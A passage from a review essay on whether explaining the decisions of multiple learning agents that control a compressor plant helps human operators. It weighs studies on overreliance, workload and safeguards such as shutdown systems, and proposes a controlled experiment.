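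Contrastive explanations would suit the compressor plant, where an operator might ask why A raised its output instead of leaving the shortage to B. Winikoff cites an experiment on self-driving cars in which contrastive explanations didn't improve people's understanding but made them significantly better at assigning accountability for a collision or near miss. An operator choosing which agent to override faces a similar task.

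Other research on reliance is mixed. *Engaging with AI* (2025) measured how often people followed correct and incorrect advice, first without explanations and then with them. Written and visual explanations each produced a small improvement that wasn't statistically significant. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026), which compares chat-based and graphical support for industrial tasks, cites a 2024 experiment in which feature-based explanations reduced overreliance on easy decisions but not on hard ones. This is a poor result for plants, where operators need the most help with hard decisions. It makes sense because people can use a list of important inputs to catch an error only if they know roughly what the answer should be.

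### Workload, speed and overreliance in control rooms

The experiments closest to real control-room work use a simulated formaldehyde plant. In *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024) divided 47 participants into two groups. One group had alarms and on-screen procedures. The other also had an AI panel that predicted a failure before the alarm, identified its root cause, gave a short procedure and recommended an exact value for the controller. Deep reinforcement learning calculated that value, but the participants entered it by hand.

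The group with AI support performed better and reported a lower workload. The effect on situational awareness, a person's grasp of what is happening and what will happen next, is less clear. The paper's abstract reports an increase, but its introduction warns of a possible decrease and of overreliance. Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues (2024) also found better performance and lower workload in *Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making*, but warn that awareness may fall as operators come to depend on the system.

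The results cannot show how much of the benefit came from the explanation. A participant who received the root cause, the procedure and the exact setting together might have ignored the cause and copied the setting. Separating these effects would require a third group that received the procedure and the setting without the cause.

Physical measurements give limited support to the claim about workload. In *Physiological Impact Assessment of Decision Support Systems on Control Room Operators*, Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues (2025) analysed data from 41 participants, mostly master's students in chemical engineering, who used the same simulator. Pupils tend to widen with mental effort, and they were significantly smaller, by 5% to 9%, in the group with AI support. Pulse was also lower, but not significantly, and skin temperature and skin conductance didn't differ significantly. Pupils also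 respond to light, and the two groups' screens weren't identical, so the screens may explain some of the difference in pupil size.

Abbas and colleagues cite a 2012 experiment in which 32 graduate students used a system that identifies the right procedure for abnormal events in a nuclear plant. The system reduced decision time and errors by 25%. The benefit may not extend to events that the designers didn't foresee. *Effects of Artificial Intelligence Decision Support Systems on Operator Trust and Workload* reports that more automation reduced mental workload but made operators less able to respond quickly and correctly to unusual situations.

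Support can increase workload too. Europe's Rail's *ATO Human Factors Impact Assessment Analysis Report* (2026) includes a Dutch simulation of automatic train operation with people in several roles. Traffic and network controllers had a higher workload because the information from the automation didn't fit their existing software and procedures. A second explanation screen could have the same effect in a plant, and the Boxberg operators already considered their screens quite full.

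### The case for safeguards instead

A plant manager who reads this evidence could reasonably decide to spend nothing on explanations. Engineers can limit what the agents may do and test those limits before starting them. An independent shutdown system works whether or not anyone understands the agents, and operators can return to manual control if the agents misbehave.

The earlier estimate of accident frequency supports this view, because the frequency is proportional to how often the compressor agents' swings trigger the shutdown. Suppose engineers add a rule that keeps B in reserve until the pressure has fallen further, and this prevents nine out of ten of those shutdowns. Explanations would match that only if they helped operators stop nine out of ten dangerous swings before the shutdown acted. None of these studies offers evidence that they could.

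Explanations also take time to produce and read. In *Human-AI Interaction in Safety-Critical Network Infrastructures*, Mussi, Metelli and colleagues define the last time to decide as the deadline minus the time an action needs to take effect. For an overloaded power line, the deadline is when the line disconnects automatically. In the compressor plant, the operator has three minutes before the high-pressure alarm. If a manual correction takes one minute to work, an explanation that arrives at the 45-second deadline for explanations leaves 75 seconds to read it and choose an action. A faster process might leave no time to read it.

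Manual fallback is the weakest of the three safeguards, because it depends on operators still being able to run the plant themselves. Europe's Rail warns that as staff move from operating to monitoring, they face more boredom, fatigue and loss of skill. At Boxberg, long quiet periods already alternate with sudden bursts of complex work. Operators therefore have to keep practising manual control in plants that rely on it.

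Limits and shutdowns also don't show the operator what caused a problem. Suppose B gets a new pressure sensor that reads too low. B keeps raising its output, while A reads the pressure correctly and cuts its output to compensate. When A can't cut any further, the pressure rises and the alarm sounds. An operator who knows only that the pressure is too high might stop A, the agent whose behaviour has changed most. If A's compressor then returned to its usual output, the pressure would rise faster.

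The shutdown would still prevent an accident, but it would also stop production, and the plant would shut down again after the restart unless somebody found the faulty sensor. A fault that stays within the limits could waste energy for months without triggering any protection. Someone still has to work out which agent to override, what is wrong and what to repair.

This reply shows that people need information, but not that they need an explanation of the agents' reasoning. A plain event list with each agent's pressure reading and output would reveal the bad sensor, because A's and B's readings would differ. An explanation is worth adding only if it helps people more than such a list does.

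Present evidence supports safeguards much more strongly than explanations for preventing accidents, so engineers shouldn't weaken a limit or a shutdown because operators have explanations. Safeguards are not a substitute for explanations in diagnosis and repair, but it is still unclear how much explanations add to good records in that work.

### The experiment nobody has reported

Each study lacks at least one feature needed for a convincing test. The last row refers to the studies of robot-team summaries described earlier.

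| Study | Professional operators | Several learning agents | Disturbances to manage | Quality of decisions measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxberg dashboard | Yes, 5 | No | No | No |
| Forecasting dashboard | Yes, 14 | No | No | No |
| GridOptions | Yes, 8 | No | Prepared tasks | No, only use of the tool |
| Pancake robot and drone | No | No | No | No |
| Formaldehyde simulator | Mostly students | No | Yes | Yes, for advice and explanation combined |
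| Robot-team summaries | No | Yes | No | No, only understanding |

The missing experiment would test professional operators on a realistic simulator in which several learning agents control one process. One group would have the normal displays, alarms and protection. A second would also have the plain event list, and a third would have all of these plus the explanations. All three groups would face the same disturbances, including sensor faults, worn equipment, a recently retrained agent, and events in which the agents are right and the best decision is not to intervene. Some explanations should be wrong, to test whether operators notice.

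The main outcomes would be whether operators override the right agent, how long they take to find the cause of a problem, how often the plant shuts down, and whether their repair keeps the problem from recurring. Researchers should also record workload and unnecessary interventions. A final session without the agents would show whether operators who had worked with explanations could still run the process by hand.

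Explanations could be tested in training simulators, as AI agents are in air traffic control. *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) describes a framework that assesses agents with the regulator-certified simulator exercises used to train and test human controllers. Expert instructors take part in the assessment. The framework does not test explanations, but plant operators also train on simulators, and the Boxberg interviews took place at a simulator training centre during the operators' regular training.

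Finding enough operators would be harder. Suppose operators find the right cause in 60% of events with the list, and the experiment should reliably detect an improvement to 80% with explanations. A standard calculation gives about 80 independent events per group. Sixteen operators could handle five events each, but one person's decisions tend to be similar, so the experiment would need more than 16 operators per group. GridOptions has only eight users, so several plants would probably have to take part.
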